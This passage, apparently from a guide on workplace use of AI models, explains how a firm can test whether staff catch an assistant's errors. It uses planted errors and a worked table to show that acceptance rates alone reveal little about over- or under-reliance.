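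Suppose the reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. A breakdown by type of error may be more useful than the total. For example, the reviewers might have caught 16 of 20 wrong figures but only 8 of 20 omissions. The firm would then know to change how people look for omissions, perhaps by having them read the source with the summary closed, instead of giving a general reminder to be careful.

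If the firm uses the results to punish individuals, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. The test is more useful for judging the check itself, including whether reviewers have enough time to do it.

### Why the acceptance rate proves little

Many firms can easily count how often staff accept an assistant's output. A high rate may look like over-reliance, but it may also mean that the output is good. Suppose three teams each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong:

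| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, of 50 | 45 | 2 | 45 |
| Right outputs overridden, of 950 | 5 | 48 | 285 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% | 67% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 5 | 48 | 5 |

Teams A and B have the same acceptance rate, but Team B lets through almost ten times as many errors. It overrides about 4% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, so its overrides are no better than chance. Team A overrides 90% of wrong outputs and about 0.5% of right ones.

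Team C catches as many errors as Team A but under-relies on the assistant, rejecting 280 more sound outputs. If redoing each one takes half an hour, that wastes 140 hours. A manager who counted only accepted errors would rate the two teams equally, and one who wanted a low acceptance rate would prefer Team C.

A firm learns more from the acceptance rate if it also knows how often the assistant is wrong. If 30% of outputs were wrong and a team accepted 95% of all outputs, it would accept at least 25 wrong outputs in every 100. If only 1% were wrong, the same acceptance rate would mean the team rejected at least four sound outputs in every 100.

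To fill in a table like this for its own teams, a firm needs to know which outputs were right. It already knows this for the test documents, because somebody has checked them. It can also check a random sample of ordinary outputs, including some that staff accepted and some that they overrode.

The firm should interpret the results separately for each level. It should expect some accepted errors at the low level, where the rule is not to check. If staff check all 900 internal memos anyway, the firm loses $30,600 a year, even though it accepts fewer errors. At the serious level, the same number of accepted errors would be a reason to stop releasing work until the check improves.

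Planted errors can cause under-reliance. Biswas cites research in which people trusted an algorithm much less after seeing it make a mistake. Staff who have just missed five planted errors may blame the assistant for them. After each test, the organiser should tell staff which errors she planted and how often the assistant made serious mistakes in the ordinary sample. If that rate has fallen far enough, the firm can drop some checks.
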